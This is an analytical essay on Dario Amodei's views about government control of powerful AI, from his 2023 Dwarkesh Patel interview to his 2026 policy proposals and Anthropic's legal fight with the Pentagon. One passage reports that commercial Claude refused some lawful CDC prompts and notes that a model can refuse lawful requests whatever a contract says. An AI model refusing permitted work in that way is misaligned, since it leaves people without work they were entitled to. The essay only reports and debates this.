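# Dario Amodei's 2023 remarks on government involvement in powerful AI

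## What Amodei said in August 2023

Dario Amodei is the chief executive of Anthropic, the American company that makes the Claude AI models. In August 2023 he told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, in *Dario Amodei (Anthropic CEO)*, that he expected governments to be substantially involved in very powerful AI and that a "politically legitimate process" had to manage it. He added that building such a system would not entitle a company to decide about it for humanity. The exchange takes up a little over three minutes of a two-hour conversation, and Amodei hedged most of it. People who argue about Anthropic's conduct now judge the company by these remarks, sometimes citing a stronger version than what he said.

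Amodei came to AI from physics. He worked on speech recognition at Baidu, the Chinese search company, and then at OpenAI, where he helped create the language models GPT-2 and GPT-3. He concluded from those years that models improve smoothly as developers add computing power and data, a practice the field calls scaling. In 2021, he founded Anthropic with his sister Daniela and other former OpenAI employees (Fortune, 2023). By the time of the interview, he thought a model that could pass for a generally well-educated person in an hour's conversation might be two or three years away. Patel and Amodei both spoke of "AGI", artificial general intelligence, meaning AI that matches or exceeds skilled people at most intellectual work. Amodei later came to prefer the term "powerful AI".

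Anthropic was then a small company that had launched Claude 2 in July. It was and still is a public benefit corporation, a legal form that lets directors weigh a stated public purpose against shareholders' returns. Amodei agreed with Patel that a leading model of that generation cost roughly $100 million, and he expected spending on the largest models to grow about a hundredfold. He also admitted that a foreign state would succeed in stealing Anthropic's models if it made doing so a top priority.

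The Dwarkesh Podcast (2023) released the interview on 8 August, when control of such systems was already a political question. On 25 July, Amodei had warned a Senate subcommittee in *Written Testimony of Dario Amodei, Ph.D* (2023) that within two to three years AI might help many more people to carry out large-scale biological attacks. A week earlier, his co-founder Jack Clark had told the United Nations Security Council in *AI Safety and Corporate Power* (2023) that AI was giving companies immense political leverage. Clark thought that solving safety might not be worth much if this concentration of power remained, because society would become so unstable.

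### The exchange about control

Patel's question came out of a discussion of misuse. Amodei had just argued that getting a model to obey leaves much unsettled, because if a model could in theory take over the world, a small group whose wishes it followed could use it to do the same. Patel then posed a case in which nobody misuses the technology and the right people have the superhuman models. He asked who those people are, and "Who is actually controlling the model five years from now?"

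Amodei expected "substantial involvement of some kind of government or assembly of government bodies" because the models would be so powerful. He called it naive to hand the model to the UN or to whoever happens to be in office, saying, "I could see that going poorly." He wanted a process that included the people building the technology, democratically elected authorities, and all the individuals it will affect.

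Amodei kept a role for the builders, which people who quote the passage against Anthropic tend to leave out. He also gave elected authorities a role, but did not say whether they could overrule the builders. The third group is more or less everybody, for a technology like this one, and he did not say whether they would vote, sit on panels, or just be consulted by officials.

Patel asked what the body would look like if the answer wasn't the president of the day. Amodei declined to describe one. He said that people love to propose broad plans, but the honest position was that "we're figuring this out as we go along". He suggested running experiments while the models were still fairly weak. "We need to figure this out in time," he said, but he immediately added that nobody could really know the answer in advance. Trying things out on weaker systems is his way of reconciling these conflicting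 remarks, but it requires enough time to learn from those systems, and his own forecasts did not allow for much.

Patel then asked whether the Long-Term Benefit Trust, which Anthropic was already setting up, would deal with this future governing body or was itself that body. Amodei called the Trust "a much narrower thing" that makes decisions for Anthropic. He said that it would gain the power to appoint a majority of the company's board over time, and that its members are a mix of experts in AI alignment (getting AI systems to act as people intend), national security and philanthropy.

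Patel then asked, if Anthropic has AGI and control of Anthropic goes to the Trust, "doesn't that imply that control of AGI itself is handed to them?" Amodei replied that it did not imply that Anthropic or any other entity should make decisions about AGI "on behalf of humanity", which he thought of as a different thing.

Patel had asked who would in fact hold the controls, but Amodei seems to have answered who ought to. Both men can be right, but Patel's worry remains, because with no other body in place, a board with a majority appointed by the Trust would control the model. Amodei went on to suggest two solutions. If Anthropic came to play a broad role, the Trust should widen to include many different people from around the world. Alternatively, the Trust could stay narrow while "some broad committee somewhere" managed the AGIs of all the companies. He then said he didn't know, warned against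 being "overly constructive and utopian", and ended by saying that people needed to start thinking now about which governmental bodies could deal with the problem.

The details Anthropic published about the Trust that September mostly support the word "narrow". The Trust has five trustees with no financial stake in the company. Anthropic's board picked the first five, and the trustees elect their successors, so neither voters nor governments have any part in choosing them. The Trust holds a special class of stock that lets it elect one of Anthropic's five directors at first, then two, then three, according to the Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance's *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust*. Anthropic promised that the Trust would be able to elect a majority within four years. It also called the arrangement an experiment. A large enough supermajority of stockholders can change the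 Trust's powers without the trustees' consent.

One sentence in Anthropic's account supports Patel, though. The company expected its board to make "the decisions of consequence on the path to transformative AI". This may refer only to Anthropic's own decisions, but if Anthropic were the first to develop transformative AI, those decisions would be a large part of what Patel was asking about.

### Slowing down, and control "until we've solved these problems"

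In two other passages of the interview, Amodei went further on the role of the state than he did in the exchange about control.

A few minutes earlier, Patel had asked how Anthropic would keep up once its rivals were spending $10 billion to train a single model. Amodei saw three possibilities. Anthropic could drop back from the frontier and do what safety research it could with weaker models. It could find the money and accept the trade-offs. Or models might become seriously dangerous at about the $10 billion scale, leading to "unilateral or multilateral or government enforced decisions not to scale as fast". He said Anthropic would support that, and he hoped things would go that way.

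Amodei acknowledged that such a slowdown would also suit Anthropic, which would no longer have to choose between falling behind and racing. That is a reason to read the remark with some care, but not to dismiss it, because he had said much the same to the Senate, where it could hurt him. He asked the Senate for a law requiring new models to pass safety tests before release, and granted that this might slow AI development substantially, which he said "may be a necessary outcome".

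Right after the exchange about control, Patel asked what people would do with a "superhuman God" in 2030, once AI had dealt with the problems everyone agrees on. Amodei disliked the framing. He said that markets and democracy let people work out for themselves how to live, and that most ideologies that began by defining the good life had led to disaster. But he said unsolved safety problems could justify "a certain amount of centralized control from the government until we've solved these problems".

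Amodei made his most statist remark while arguing for decentralisation. About twenty minutes later, he returned to that argument, saying that any good future had to end with something more decentralised than a godlike AI. The government control he allowed for was partial, temporary and conditional on the danger. Patel didn't ask, and Amodei didn't say, who would declare the safety problems solved and so end that control. This is a serious gap, because governments do not always give back emergency powers on schedule.

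### How the common paraphrase compares

The stronger version of Amodei's remarks in circulation is partly fair. In that version, he said roughly that state involvement in AGI was inevitable, that control by a private company would be illegitimate, and that government should therefore take charge before powerful AI arrives.

Amodei expected heavy state involvement in powerful AI, but he didn't call it inevitable. About governments he said "I think it's going to involve" them, which is a fairly confident forecast but not a certainty. He used the word "inevitable" once in the two-hour interview, on the unrelated point of how hard it is to get a complicated message across. He was generally wary of such predictions, and later in the interview he called his own record at predicting the social and economic side of AI "terrible". Calling state involvement "inevitable" also blurs the difference between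 expecting it and wanting it. Someone can expect the state to step in and still object to how it does so. This became a practical matter in 2026 when, as Fortune (2026) reported, the Pentagon demanded unfettered use of Anthropic's models for all legal purposes.

He never called company control "illegitimate" either. The inference is a reasonable one all the same. If a legitimate process has to include elected authorities and the people affected, then a company that decides alone does not have one. Strictly speaking, he only denied that owning AGI would give Anthropic the right to decide for everyone, and did not say outright that it must not. But he went straight on to ways of widening the circle, so it seems fair to credit him with the view that no single company should decide for humanity. (He has since been blunter about companies, naming them in January 2026 as the "next tier of risk"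 after authoritarian governments, according to Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026).)

The inference does not support the idea that private companies should not build or sell such systems. The same standard also rules out a president deciding alone, so a paraphrase that applies it only to companies leaves out half of his answer.

Clark's speech is closer to the paraphrase than anything Amodei said. According to the United Nations record, Clark told the Security Council, "We cannot leave the development of artificial intelligence solely to private-sector actors." The two men are easy to confuse because they lead the same company and spoke within weeks of each other. But even Clark said "solely", and his main practical request was for governments to get better at testing AI systems.

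The timing clause is based on two short remarks by Amodei, that the question needed an answer "in time" and that thinking about governmental bodies should start now. Together with his suggestion of experiments on weaker systems, these remarks support the reading that he wanted the work done before powerful AI arrived. He set no deadline, and he did not say that companies should wait to build AGI until a legitimate body exists. That position would be far more demanding and would bind Anthropic directly.

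That leaves the claim that government should "take charge", which people often hear as nationalisation. At least three different things go under the name of government control:

- Regulation leaves a company in private hands and making its own decisions, within rules that the state enforces. The mandatory tests in Amodei's Senate testimony are an example.
- A shared governing process gives other people part of the authority over the decisions themselves, such as whether to release a model. Ownership need not change. This is what Amodei was reaching for with Patel, and his committee for all the companies' AGIs would be one form of it.
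- Nationalisation means that the state owns the company or directly runs it.

The boundaries between forms of government involvement are blurry. The Cairo Review essay *Will Washington and Beijing Nationalize AI Labs?* (2026) treats outright seizure as the far end of a continuum and argues that authority over a model's release now matters more than who owns the company. The R Street Institute, a think tank that opposes nationalisation in any form, also applies the word to "soft" versions such as government equity stakes. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) adds international options, separating national rules from an agency like the one that inspects nuclear sites, a non-proliferation treaty, and a US-led public-private partnership.

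A person can want one of these and oppose another without contradiction. The venture capitalist Marc Andreessen joked that everyone who had favoured "government control of AI" now opposed it, but the joke depends on the phrase meaning the same thing both times. The podcast host Robert Wiblin quotes Andreessen in order to disagree with him.

In 2023 Amodei backed regulation in specific terms but was vague about the shared process he supported. He did not endorse nationalisation, and neither he nor Patel used the word. They came closest when they discussed the Manhattan Project. Amodei admired the physicist Leo Szilard for keeping his early nuclear work secret and giving it to the British Admiralty, and he said that a physicist whom the government asked to join the project, in a war with the Nazis, had little choice. But he was answering questions about the 1940s, and he cautioned that comparisons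 with AI might be Silicon Valley's "delusions of grandeur". His sentence about centralised control is better evidence for anyone who wants to count him as a supporter of nationalisation, but it could cover anything from strict licensing to a temporary takeover, and he didn't say which he meant.

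## How Amodei has restated the view since 2023

Amodei still doesn't want a company, or whoever is in office, to decide alone about powerful AI. But he now asks for much more than he did when he spoke with Patel in 2023. By June 2026, he wanted the American government to be able to stop a company from releasing a dangerous model.

The 2026 proposal partly returns to what Amodei wanted in July 2023, when he asked the Senate for mandatory safety tests. In 2024 he had mixed feelings about SB 1047, a California bill on catastrophic AI risks, and wrote two public letters about it. In 2025 Anthropic backed transparency laws, which make developers publish safety procedures and report incidents but do not let the state stop a release.

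### "A few companies"

In a November 2025 interview with Anderson Cooper for the CBS programme *60 Minutes*, Amodei said he was "deeply uncomfortable with these decisions being made by a few companies" (Rogelberg, 2025) and called for heavier regulation. He had discussed a future AGI with Patel, but here he was objecting to an existing arrangement in which he was one of the few people deciding.

Two months later he published "The Adolescence of Technology", a long essay on the dangers of AI. Axios called it a sequel to "Machines of Loving Grace", his 2024 essay on what AI could do for the world. He ranked AI companies as a risk behind authoritarian governments and doubted that the companies would restrain one another. He explained this doubt to Patel soon afterwards, describing three or four companies "all building models that are derived from the same thing". He thought the world might turn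 out to favour attackers, so that one person or one model could do damage that nobody else could prevent.

That doubt removes an obvious defence of private control, which is that competition restrains any one company. If competition doesn't do this, someone outside the industry has to provide the restraint.

### The second interview with Patel

Amodei returned to the podcast in February 2026 for the episode *Dario Amodei — "We are near the end of the exponential"*. Patel asked him how a world with huge numbers of AIs, some pursuing goals that nobody intended, could stay stable. Amodei said that in the short run there were few developers, and each needed to put safeguards in place. For the long run he wanted "some architecture of governance" that could manage people, AI systems and mixtures of the two while preserving human freedom. It would probably include AI systems that watch for threats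 such as bioterrorism. He acknowledged that such monitoring could itself threaten civil liberties, and said that its builders would have to protect constitutional rights.

As in 2023, Amodei did not say what this architecture would look like. He thought governments might have to work together, but then said he didn't know. He was worried about speed. He said that over a hundred years society would make mistakes and develop the mechanisms it needed, as it had with explosives and video cameras, but that it would not have a hundred years with AI.

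He was more definite about regulation. Patel brought up a Tennessee bill that would make it an offence to train an AI to give emotional support. Amodei called the bill dumb, but he opposed a federal plan to ban all state regulation of AI for ten years, because nobody had proposed any federal rules to replace the states' rules. He would accept a single federal standard that overrode state laws. He also said stricter laws might become necessary "as soon as later this year", such as one requiring developers to run classifiers, programs that detect and block requests for help with biological weapons.

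In the conversation, Patel asked how anyone should set the principles in Claude's constitution, a document Anthropic uses to train its models. He pointed out that people at Anthropic write the document and can change it whenever they like, although it guides systems on which much of the economy may come to depend. Amodei described three ways of revising the principles. Anthropic can revise its own text, outsiders can compare different companies' constitutions and press each company to adopt the best parts, and society at large can contribute. As an example of public input, he mentioned an experiment in which Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project polled members of the public and used some of their answers.

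That poll is an example of the trials on weaker systems that he recommended in 2023. But he conceded that it would be harder to repeat, because the newer constitution consists of principles that have to cohere, while the old one was a list of dos and don'ts. He then raised a stronger option, in which a legislature could write an opening section for every company's constitution that would take precedence over the rest. He called the idea crazy and said "I wouldn't do that", because it was too rigid and legislatures were too slow. He wondered whether a lighter version might work, without elaborating.

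Near the end, Patel asked what future historians would miss about this period. Amodei said, in part, that he feared the most consequential decision might reach him as a half-page memo, with two minutes to choose between A and B. In his example, he replies, "I have to eat lunch. Let's do B." He was joking, but the example is about as good an argument as he has given against leaving such decisions to people like him.

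### Why he opposes a takeover

By the summer of 2026, people were openly discussing whether the state should seize AI companies. Anthropic had built Claude Mythos Preview, a model so good at finding software vulnerabilities that the company gave it only to selected organisations. In a dispute over limits that Amodei defended in a CBS News interview, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth had declared Anthropic a supply chain risk, which restricts military contractors from doing business with the company.

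In Bloomberg Originals' *Inside Anthropic, the $965 Billion AI Juggernaut*, released on 10 June, Emily Chang asked Amodei why a government would let a private company control something so powerful. He called this a very serious question and said he shared the concern, but he didn't think the government should "outright take us over". He argued that earlier powerful technologies, such as nuclear weapons, the internet and GPS, came from government, whereas private companies had built AI and the government was getting involved late. He called this "a dangerous and unstable situation" and said he would not have chosen it.

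"I'm scared of companies having it, but I'm also scared of government having it," he told her. His remedy was to require that models be tested and audited before release. He also mocked a group in Silicon Valley who had treated even transparency rules as fatal to innovation and then, when the first real danger appeared, wanted the government to seize everything.

This settles the question of outright nationalisation, which the 2023 interview left open. His wording still allows for partial state control, and he didn't say which forms he would accept.

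Chang also asked why anyone should be comfortable with Anthropic choosing who got Mythos. Amodei replied that the company had acted on a specific fear about cybersecurity, that it might not have chosen the recipients perfectly, and that holding the model back had lost it a great deal of business. These are reasons to think the decision was sincere and perhaps right, but they don't give Anthropic the authority to make it, at least by the standard he had set out with Patel. He came closer to addressing the question of authority later in the interview, when he said that distrust was a rational starting position for anyone who knew nothing about him or Anthropic. He also called J. Robert Oppenheimer, the physicist who led the Manhattan Project's laboratory, a "failure case", because powerful technology should not depend on figures who try to be at the centre of everything. He thought things would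 end well only with "checks and balances everywhere".

### What he proposed in June 2026

Amodei sets out his position most fully in *Policy on the AI Exponential*, an essay published the same month. He argues that AI's risks are now clear enough to justify binding rules modeled on those of the Federal Aviation Administration, which certifies an aircraft before it may carry passengers and can ground it afterwards. He wants a similar process for frontier models, so that the government can block or reverse a release.

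The process would begin with a threshold of compute, the amount of calculation that goes into a model. Only models above the threshold would need testing, so companies building small models would be exempt. Developers can estimate a model's compute in advance, so they would know whether the law applied. However, compute is only a rough guide to danger, and Amodei does not give a number for the threshold.

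A qualified third party would then test each covered model for four risks:

- whether it could help someone carry out serious cyberattacks;
- whether it could help someone make biological weapons;
- whether people could lose control of it;
- whether it could automate research and development in a way that speeds up the other three.

The tester could be a government agency or one of several private organisations that the government authorises and inspects. Amodei calls the private version a "regulatory markets" approach.

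If the results showed an unacceptable risk, the government could block or deter the model's deployment, but only on the four listed grounds. Amodei says the law must guard against political favouritism and arbitrary decisions, but he doesn't say how. The narrow grounds and the outside assessment would give some protection, because an official who wanted to punish a disfavoured company would need a test result to cite. That protection would be weaker if a government agency ran the tests, since the government would then both produce the evidence and act on it. Private testers would be more independent, but they would still need the state's authorisation. An appeal to a court would help in either case, but Amodei doesn't mention one in the essay.

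The companies would also have to report safety incidents in the four areas promptly and protect their model weights (the files of numbers that make up a trained model) from theft. The security rule addresses a weakness that Amodei admitted in 2023.

Amodei adds that all this may not be enough. The most powerful systems may come to resemble "weaponizable nuclear materials" more than aircraft, and governments might then need more aggressive measures. His example is severe biological risk, where attackers have a strong advantage over defenders and a catastrophe could be far worse than one caused by hacking. He doesn't name the measures or say who would decide when they were needed, just as in 2023 he didn't say who would end a period of government control.

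### Why he fears the state as well

Amodei believes AI may become as dangerous as nuclear material, but he resists the conclusion that the state should own it. His reasons, which are the strongest part of his case, are in the essay's section on civil liberties.

Amodei accepts that a state has a legitimate interest in protecting its people, often an existential one. Democracies have limited state power through centuries of law, including, in America, several constitutional amendments and restrictions on using the military at home. But some of the protection against abuse of that power comes from the people a government needs to carry out its orders. Trained soldiers may refuse an unlawful command, but he fears that an army of autonomous drones would obey it. AI could also extend surveillance by analysing widely available information at massive scale to work out the most private details of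 every citizen's life, which lawmakers never contemplated when they wrote current law. Because these abuses could happen quickly or in secret, he wants safeguards in place beforehand.

Amodei suggests four safeguards. Autonomous weapons should be subject to courts, legislation and senior human officers, perhaps with a legal panel or the judiciary holding an off switch. Governments should not use fully autonomous weapons at home, and this ban should cover police forces too. Congress should close the loophole that lets agencies buy data Americans have shared with private companies and analyse it in bulk. Anyone facing adverse government action, such as a prosecution or a regulatory case, should have access to AI at least as capable as the government's.

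The last of these fits badly with nationalisation, because if the state owned the only frontier models, a defendant would depend on the prosecuting government for an adequate defence.

Amodei then applies the argument to companies, citing the East India Company and the American Gilded Age as cases in which firms captured the state or took on some of its functions. He worries that AI will soon be so capable that "it cannot safely be fully entrusted to either governments or companies", and he wants checks on both. For companies, these are regulation and more internal separation of power than private firms usually have. He offers the Long-Term Benefit Trust as one example and says the industry should look for mechanisms that go further.

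The position is coherent, because a government that can block a release limits the company, and a company the government doesn't own has some ability to refuse it. The position also leaves Anthropic in private hands, which is a reason to examine it closely but doesn't make it wrong. Its main weakness is that Amodei doesn't say who should prevail when a company and an elected government disagree about something the law allows.

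### What is still missing from the 2023 process

Elected authorities would gain more from the essay's proposals than the other groups Amodei wanted in a legitimate process. They could veto releases over four kinds of danger, a much larger role than the vague involvement he had predicted. But companies would still decide what to build, which values to train into it and, except where those dangers arise, who can use it.

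Amodei offers the people affected much less: rights against the state, help if they lose their jobs, and the ordinary influence of voters. He describes public worry about AI as "democratic accountability working as it should", which is fair, but worrying does not give people a formal role in the process. The poll and the legislated constitution he discussed with Patel would have given the public a more direct say, but neither is among the June proposals.

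Amodei has since expanded on the "assembly of government bodies" he mentioned in 2023. He now wants a coalition that starts with democracies, coordinates its safety rules, shares chips among its members and denies them to adversaries. Each country would keep full authority over its own affairs, and he hopes the whole world will eventually join. He had told Patel that he expected a negotiation over the world order after powerful AI and wanted democracies to have the stronger position in it, though he didn't think it right for them to take complete control. This approach is sensible if authoritarian governments would use AI to make themselves permanent. But it is hard to reconcile with a process for all the individuals affected, because people who live under those governments would have no voice in the coalition's rules until their rulers joined.

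His public tone grew more urgent over the summer. In August he conceded that AI suffers from a crisis of trust (Ma, 2026, *Dario Amodei admits AI suffers from a crisis of trust*). In September he called the pace of development a warning sign, accused the industry of having lied about the risks for too long, and said it needed to slow down (CBS News, 2026, *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei*). Bolt's *Anthropic CEO Says He's 'Uncomfortable' With AI Being Built by Private Companies* (2026) reported that he had always found it very strange for a private company to be building AI, and that he preferred joint governance to control by the government alone.

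In 2023 Amodei hoped for a government-enforced slowdown if models became seriously dangerous, and by September 2026 he was urging one. His June proposals would do little to produce one, because they let the government block a model's deployment but don't cover stopping its training or its use inside the company that built it. Automated research, one of the four risks, can arise inside the company before any release. Amodei told Bloomberg Originals that Mythos had "incredibly accelerated research within Anthropic" while the company was still withholding it from the public.

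## The charge that Anthropic resisted the government when it stepped in

In February 2026, Anthropic refused to allow the Pentagon unrestricted lawful use of Claude, and the Pentagon responded by trying to shut the company out of military business. Critics thought this showed that Anthropic stopped wanting the government involved in AI once it got involved. The charge of hypocrisy is mostly wrong, because Amodei never said that a company must do whatever an official asks. A stronger complaint is that an unelected company gains influence over military policy when it supplies something the military depends on.

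### Two limits and a deadline

American defence and intelligence agencies had used Claude since 2024. Anthropic's terms for the Pentagon always ruled out mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare, in which weapons pick targets and fire with no human involved. In autumn 2025 the Pentagon, which now calls itself the Department of War, told Anthropic to remove every restriction and accept a clause allowing "all lawful uses". Anthropic dropped most of its restrictions but kept these two, according to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026).

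Amodei defended the two limits on different grounds in a CBS News interview, *Read the full transcript of our interview with Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei*. He thought America might one day need fully autonomous weapons, but said current models were too unreliable to run them and nobody had settled who would oversee them. He had offered to help the Pentagon develop prototypes. On surveillance, he said the technology had advanced faster than the law, and cited the bulk-data loophole that he later asked Congress to close.

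A company can justify the weapons limit more easily, because a developer knows a good deal about when its product fails. The surveillance limit depends mainly on a political judgement about what the state should be able to do to its citizens. Building Claude gives Amodei no special authority on that question, though he may well be right.

Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth met Amodei on 24 February. He praised Claude's "exquisite capabilities", called Anthropic's concerns understandable, and gave the company until 5 p.m. on the 27th to accept the clause. If it refused, he would designate it a supply chain risk, or he might instead use the Defense Production Act, a Korean War-era law, to make Anthropic supply Claude without the limits. The two threats are hard to reconcile, since the first implies that the company is a danger to national security and the second that it is essential to it. Amodei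 publicly refused on the 26th.

Accounts differ on when the designation happened because the government acted in stages. On 27 February President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology. A little over an hour later, Hegseth announced on X that he was directing his department to designate the company. He also barred military contractors from "any commercial activity with Anthropic", which he had no legal authority to do. He signed the formal determination on 3 March, and Anthropic received the letter the next day. *Federal court says US government can label Anthropic a supply chain risk* (Huamani, 2026) uses the February date, while the court order reproduced in The Volokh Conspiracy's *D.C. Circuit Declines to Stay Department of War's "Supply-Chain Risk" Designation* (2026) uses 3 March.

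### Two laws and two rulings

Anthropic sued in two courts on 9 March, because the Pentagon had relied on two laws. So far it has won one case and lost the other.

The California case concerns a procurement law that Congress passed in 2010 with foreign saboteurs in mind, covering the risk that "an adversary may sabotage" or otherwise subvert a national security system. Judge Rita Lin blocked the government's measures on 26 March and ruled for Anthropic on most of its claims on 27 August. She found that the government had punished the company for its public criticism and had not given it a hearing first. Her evidence showed that on 4 March, the day after Hegseth signed the determination, his under secretary Emil Michael was still negotiating with Amodei and wrote, "I think we are very close here." The government also conceded that Claude was no riskier than any other "black box" AI model.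 Its remaining argument was that it could not trust Anthropic. The government's appeal was still open in October, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. U.S. Department of War*.

The Washington case concerns a 2018 law with a broader definition of risk. The D.C. Circuit, the federal appeals court there, upheld that designation by two votes to one on 25 September. The majority said the law requires no bad motive, because the definition "turns on what Anthropic does, not why Anthropic does it". Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026) reports that the majority also found the Pentagon had excluded Anthropic for refusing an essential contract term, not for supporting AI regulation. Judge Karen Henderson dissented because she thought the law covered deliberate subversion, not a contractor that openly enforces limits on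 how customers use its product. She also warned that any company that replaced Anthropic would have to accept the secretary's demands or risk the same label.

On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full court to rehear the case, arguing that the ruling gives the secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors (Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026)). The court had not answered by 20 November, when Morse predicted that it would probably agree to rehear the case (*The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?* (2026)). Meanwhile, the Pentagon can keep removing Claude from its systems and barring it from defence work.

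Neither case was about whether the Pentagon had to buy from Anthropic. Lin wrote that the Pentagon was free to choose its supplier, and Amodei had repeatedly offered to help it switch to another.

### Andreessen's charge of hypocrisy

Marc Andreessen joked that everyone who had wanted government control of AI now opposed it, and the joke has a serious argument behind it. People who ask for state power over a technology cannot choose which officials will use that power. If they object the first time a government does something they dislike, perhaps they only wanted control by people who agree with them.

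Wiblin (2026), in *Are Anthropic and its supporters hypocritical, naive, and anti-democratic?*, replies that he might support a law letting a fire chief close streets for public safety and still oppose a chief who closed them to collect bribes. People care how a government uses its power as well as whether it has any. The comparison slightly favors his side, because taking bribes is a crime and the D.C. Circuit later held that Hegseth had acted within his authority. But Wiblin's second answer doesn't depend on the law. A person can think that city governments should decide on zoning and still object when the mayor blocks all new housing. Noticing this real tension between a process and its results does not make anyone a hypocrite.

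Amodei's record also counts against the charge. He had asked for regulation requiring safety tests and transparency, which is nearly the opposite of the government's demand that Anthropic drop two safeguards. He had also told Patel in 2023 that handing a model to whoever was in office could go badly.

Patel made a more useful version of Andreessen's complaint in his March 2026 essay, *The most important question nobody's asking about AI*. He opposed the government's punishment of Anthropic, and the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* lists a brief with his name on it that supports the company. But he thought Anthropic had been naive to campaign for regulation. He argued that the government had just used two laws unrelated to AI to pressure an AI company, and that regulation would give it a law written for that purpose. An ambitious leader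 could interpret terms such as "catastrophic risk" and "autonomy risk" however they needed to. For example, a model that refused to help with mass surveillance might count as an autonomy risk because it disobeyed the government.

Amodei's June proposals partly meet this objection because they limit the grounds for blocking a model to four and require an outside test. However, one of those grounds is that people could lose control of the model, which is close to the category Patel expected officials to stretch. Patel admitted that some regulation might be inevitable and that he didn't know how to design a system that a government couldn't abuse. He preferred to ban specific harmful uses, such as cyberattacks, and to pass laws restraining the government's use of AI. Amodei also wants to restrain the government's use of AI, so the two men differ mainly over whether officials should be able to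 stop a release.

### Luckey's case for elected leaders

Palmer Luckey, who founded the military contractor Anduril, asked, "Should our military be regulated by our elected leaders, or corporate executives?" His argument is stronger than the slogan, because even a limit that everybody likes needs interpreting. Someone has to decide what counts as an autonomous weapon, what counts as defensive, and whether defending an asset in the middle of an attack qualifies. A supplier with a say in these decisions has a say in military policy, and voters can't remove Amodei as they can a president who decides badly. Joel Thayer of the America First Policy Institute, a think tank that backed the Pentagon in court, takes a similar position. Thayer (2026), in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling*, accepts that a company may criticise the government and decline its business, but objects when a vendor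 of critical AI "reserves control over lawful military uses".

When CBS News asked Amodei why Americans should trust him over their government, he replied that a private company can choose what to sell and that the Pentagon could hire someone else. He said he would have disagreed with that decision but respected it. The interviewer pointed out that Boeing doesn't tell the military what to do with its aircraft. Amodei answered that a general understands roughly how an aircraft works, whereas AI is new and changing very fast. That answer is a fair defence of the weapons limit but a weak defence of the surveillance limit, because a general can know whether he is spying on Americans without understanding how Claude works.

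Wiblin argues that Luckey conflates two ideas. He says democracy requires that voters choose their leaders and that those leaders decide on national security, but not that private people supply their labour and products for any purpose the government names, or face ruin if they refuse. He also cites a poll by YouGov and *The Economist* in which Americans preferred, by almost two to one, letting AI companies limit military use of their products to letting the armed forces use them as they choose. The poll makes it hard to call Anthropic's limits unpopular, but it doesn't answer Luckey's complaint, which is about who has authority, because a company doesn't gain authority by agreeing with most of the public.

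The charge therefore depends largely on whether Anthropic was refusing to supply something or trying to control how the military operated. A customer can go elsewhere when a supplier refuses, but a supplier with control can require the customer to ask permission.

Most of the evidence suggests refusal rather than resistance. The limits existed only in writing. Once a model was running on Pentagon systems, Anthropic could not alter it, shut it down or see what anyone asked it, according to undisputed evidence in the Northern District of California's order. Hegseth told Amodei that he had many other vendors. OpenAI announced an agreement for classified work on the same day Hegseth announced the designation.

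Some of the evidence supports Luckey, though. Anthropic was one of the few leading developers with models available for classified work. Amodei told CBS News that officers had warned him that losing Claude would set them back six months, a year or perhaps more. He meant this as a reason not to cut Anthropic off, but it also shows that the government was not entirely free to switch suppliers, which is why a refusal from Anthropic mattered so much.

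Michael also said in a court declaration that Anthropic's leaders had told the Pentagon at a December 2025 meeting to call them in real time if it needed an exception to one of the limits. Calling for an exception would be close to asking permission. Lin treated the proposal as an offer of flexibility and found no evidence that Anthropic had sought any other role in operational decisions. For the Pentagon, though, an exception that depends on reaching someone at Anthropic is of little use in a war.

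Officials also worried about an Anthropic executive who had asked a contractor about Claude's role in a military operation. Press reports that Anthropic gave the court identified the operation as the January raid that captured Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro. The record doesn't show what the executive was concerned about, and Amodei told the Pentagon before the designation that Anthropic had no objection to that use. The episode is weak evidence of an attempt to interfere.

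A better argument for the Pentagon is that Anthropic shapes what Claude will do whenever it trains a new version. Anthropic gave assurances that it had no remote "kill switch", but the D.C. Circuit's majority answered that the department could not keep using models "trapped in amber". In a mild example from 2025, the ordinary commercial version of Claude refused some prompts from the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention. Anthropic worked to fix the problem, and nothing suggests bad faith, but a model can refuse a lawful request whatever the contract says. The Pentagon tests each new version before using it, which reduces this risk but doesn't remove it. The same risk applies to every AI supplier, so it is a weak reason to punish just one.

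Patel concludes that, as defense secretary, he would probably have turned down Anthropic's terms. He imagines Elon Musk selling Starlink, his satellite internet service, to a Democratic administration while keeping the right to cancel if he thought it was fighting a war Congress hadn't authorised. No military could accept that clause, he argues, even though it sounds reasonable. Wiblin also thinks the Pentagon could reasonably have ended the contract. He adds that Anthropic couldn't have cut off the military suddenly, and that the government accepted the same termination conditions from OpenAI within weeks, which suggests they weren't so intolerable.

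Luckey's argument therefore justifies finding another supplier, but not trying to stop other companies from doing business with Anthropic, because that wouldn't help put elected leaders back in charge of the military. His argument will become stronger if the armed forces come to rely on AI for most of their work and only one or two companies can provide it.

### Thompson's argument from power

In *Anthropic and Alignment*, Ben Thompson of the technology newsletter Stratechery calls Luckey's argument a good one but makes one he considers more basic and brutal. He starts from Amodei's comparison, at Davos in January 2026, of selling advanced chips to China with "selling nuclear weapons to North Korea". Thompson takes the comparison literally. Nuclear weapons limit what even the United States can do, which is why it can bomb Iran but not North Korea. If AI is that powerful, he argues, a company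 that builds it and dictates terms to the military is creating a rival centre of power, which no state will tolerate, whatever its laws say. In his view, the government will destroy Anthropic or remove Amodei unless the company accepts a subordinate position and leaves decisions about use to Congress and the president.

Thompson doesn't want Anthropic destroyed, and he concedes that current models are nowhere near rivalling the American military. His argument has a gap because it is about where AI is heading, whereas Hegseth was punishing a company over a contract in 2026.

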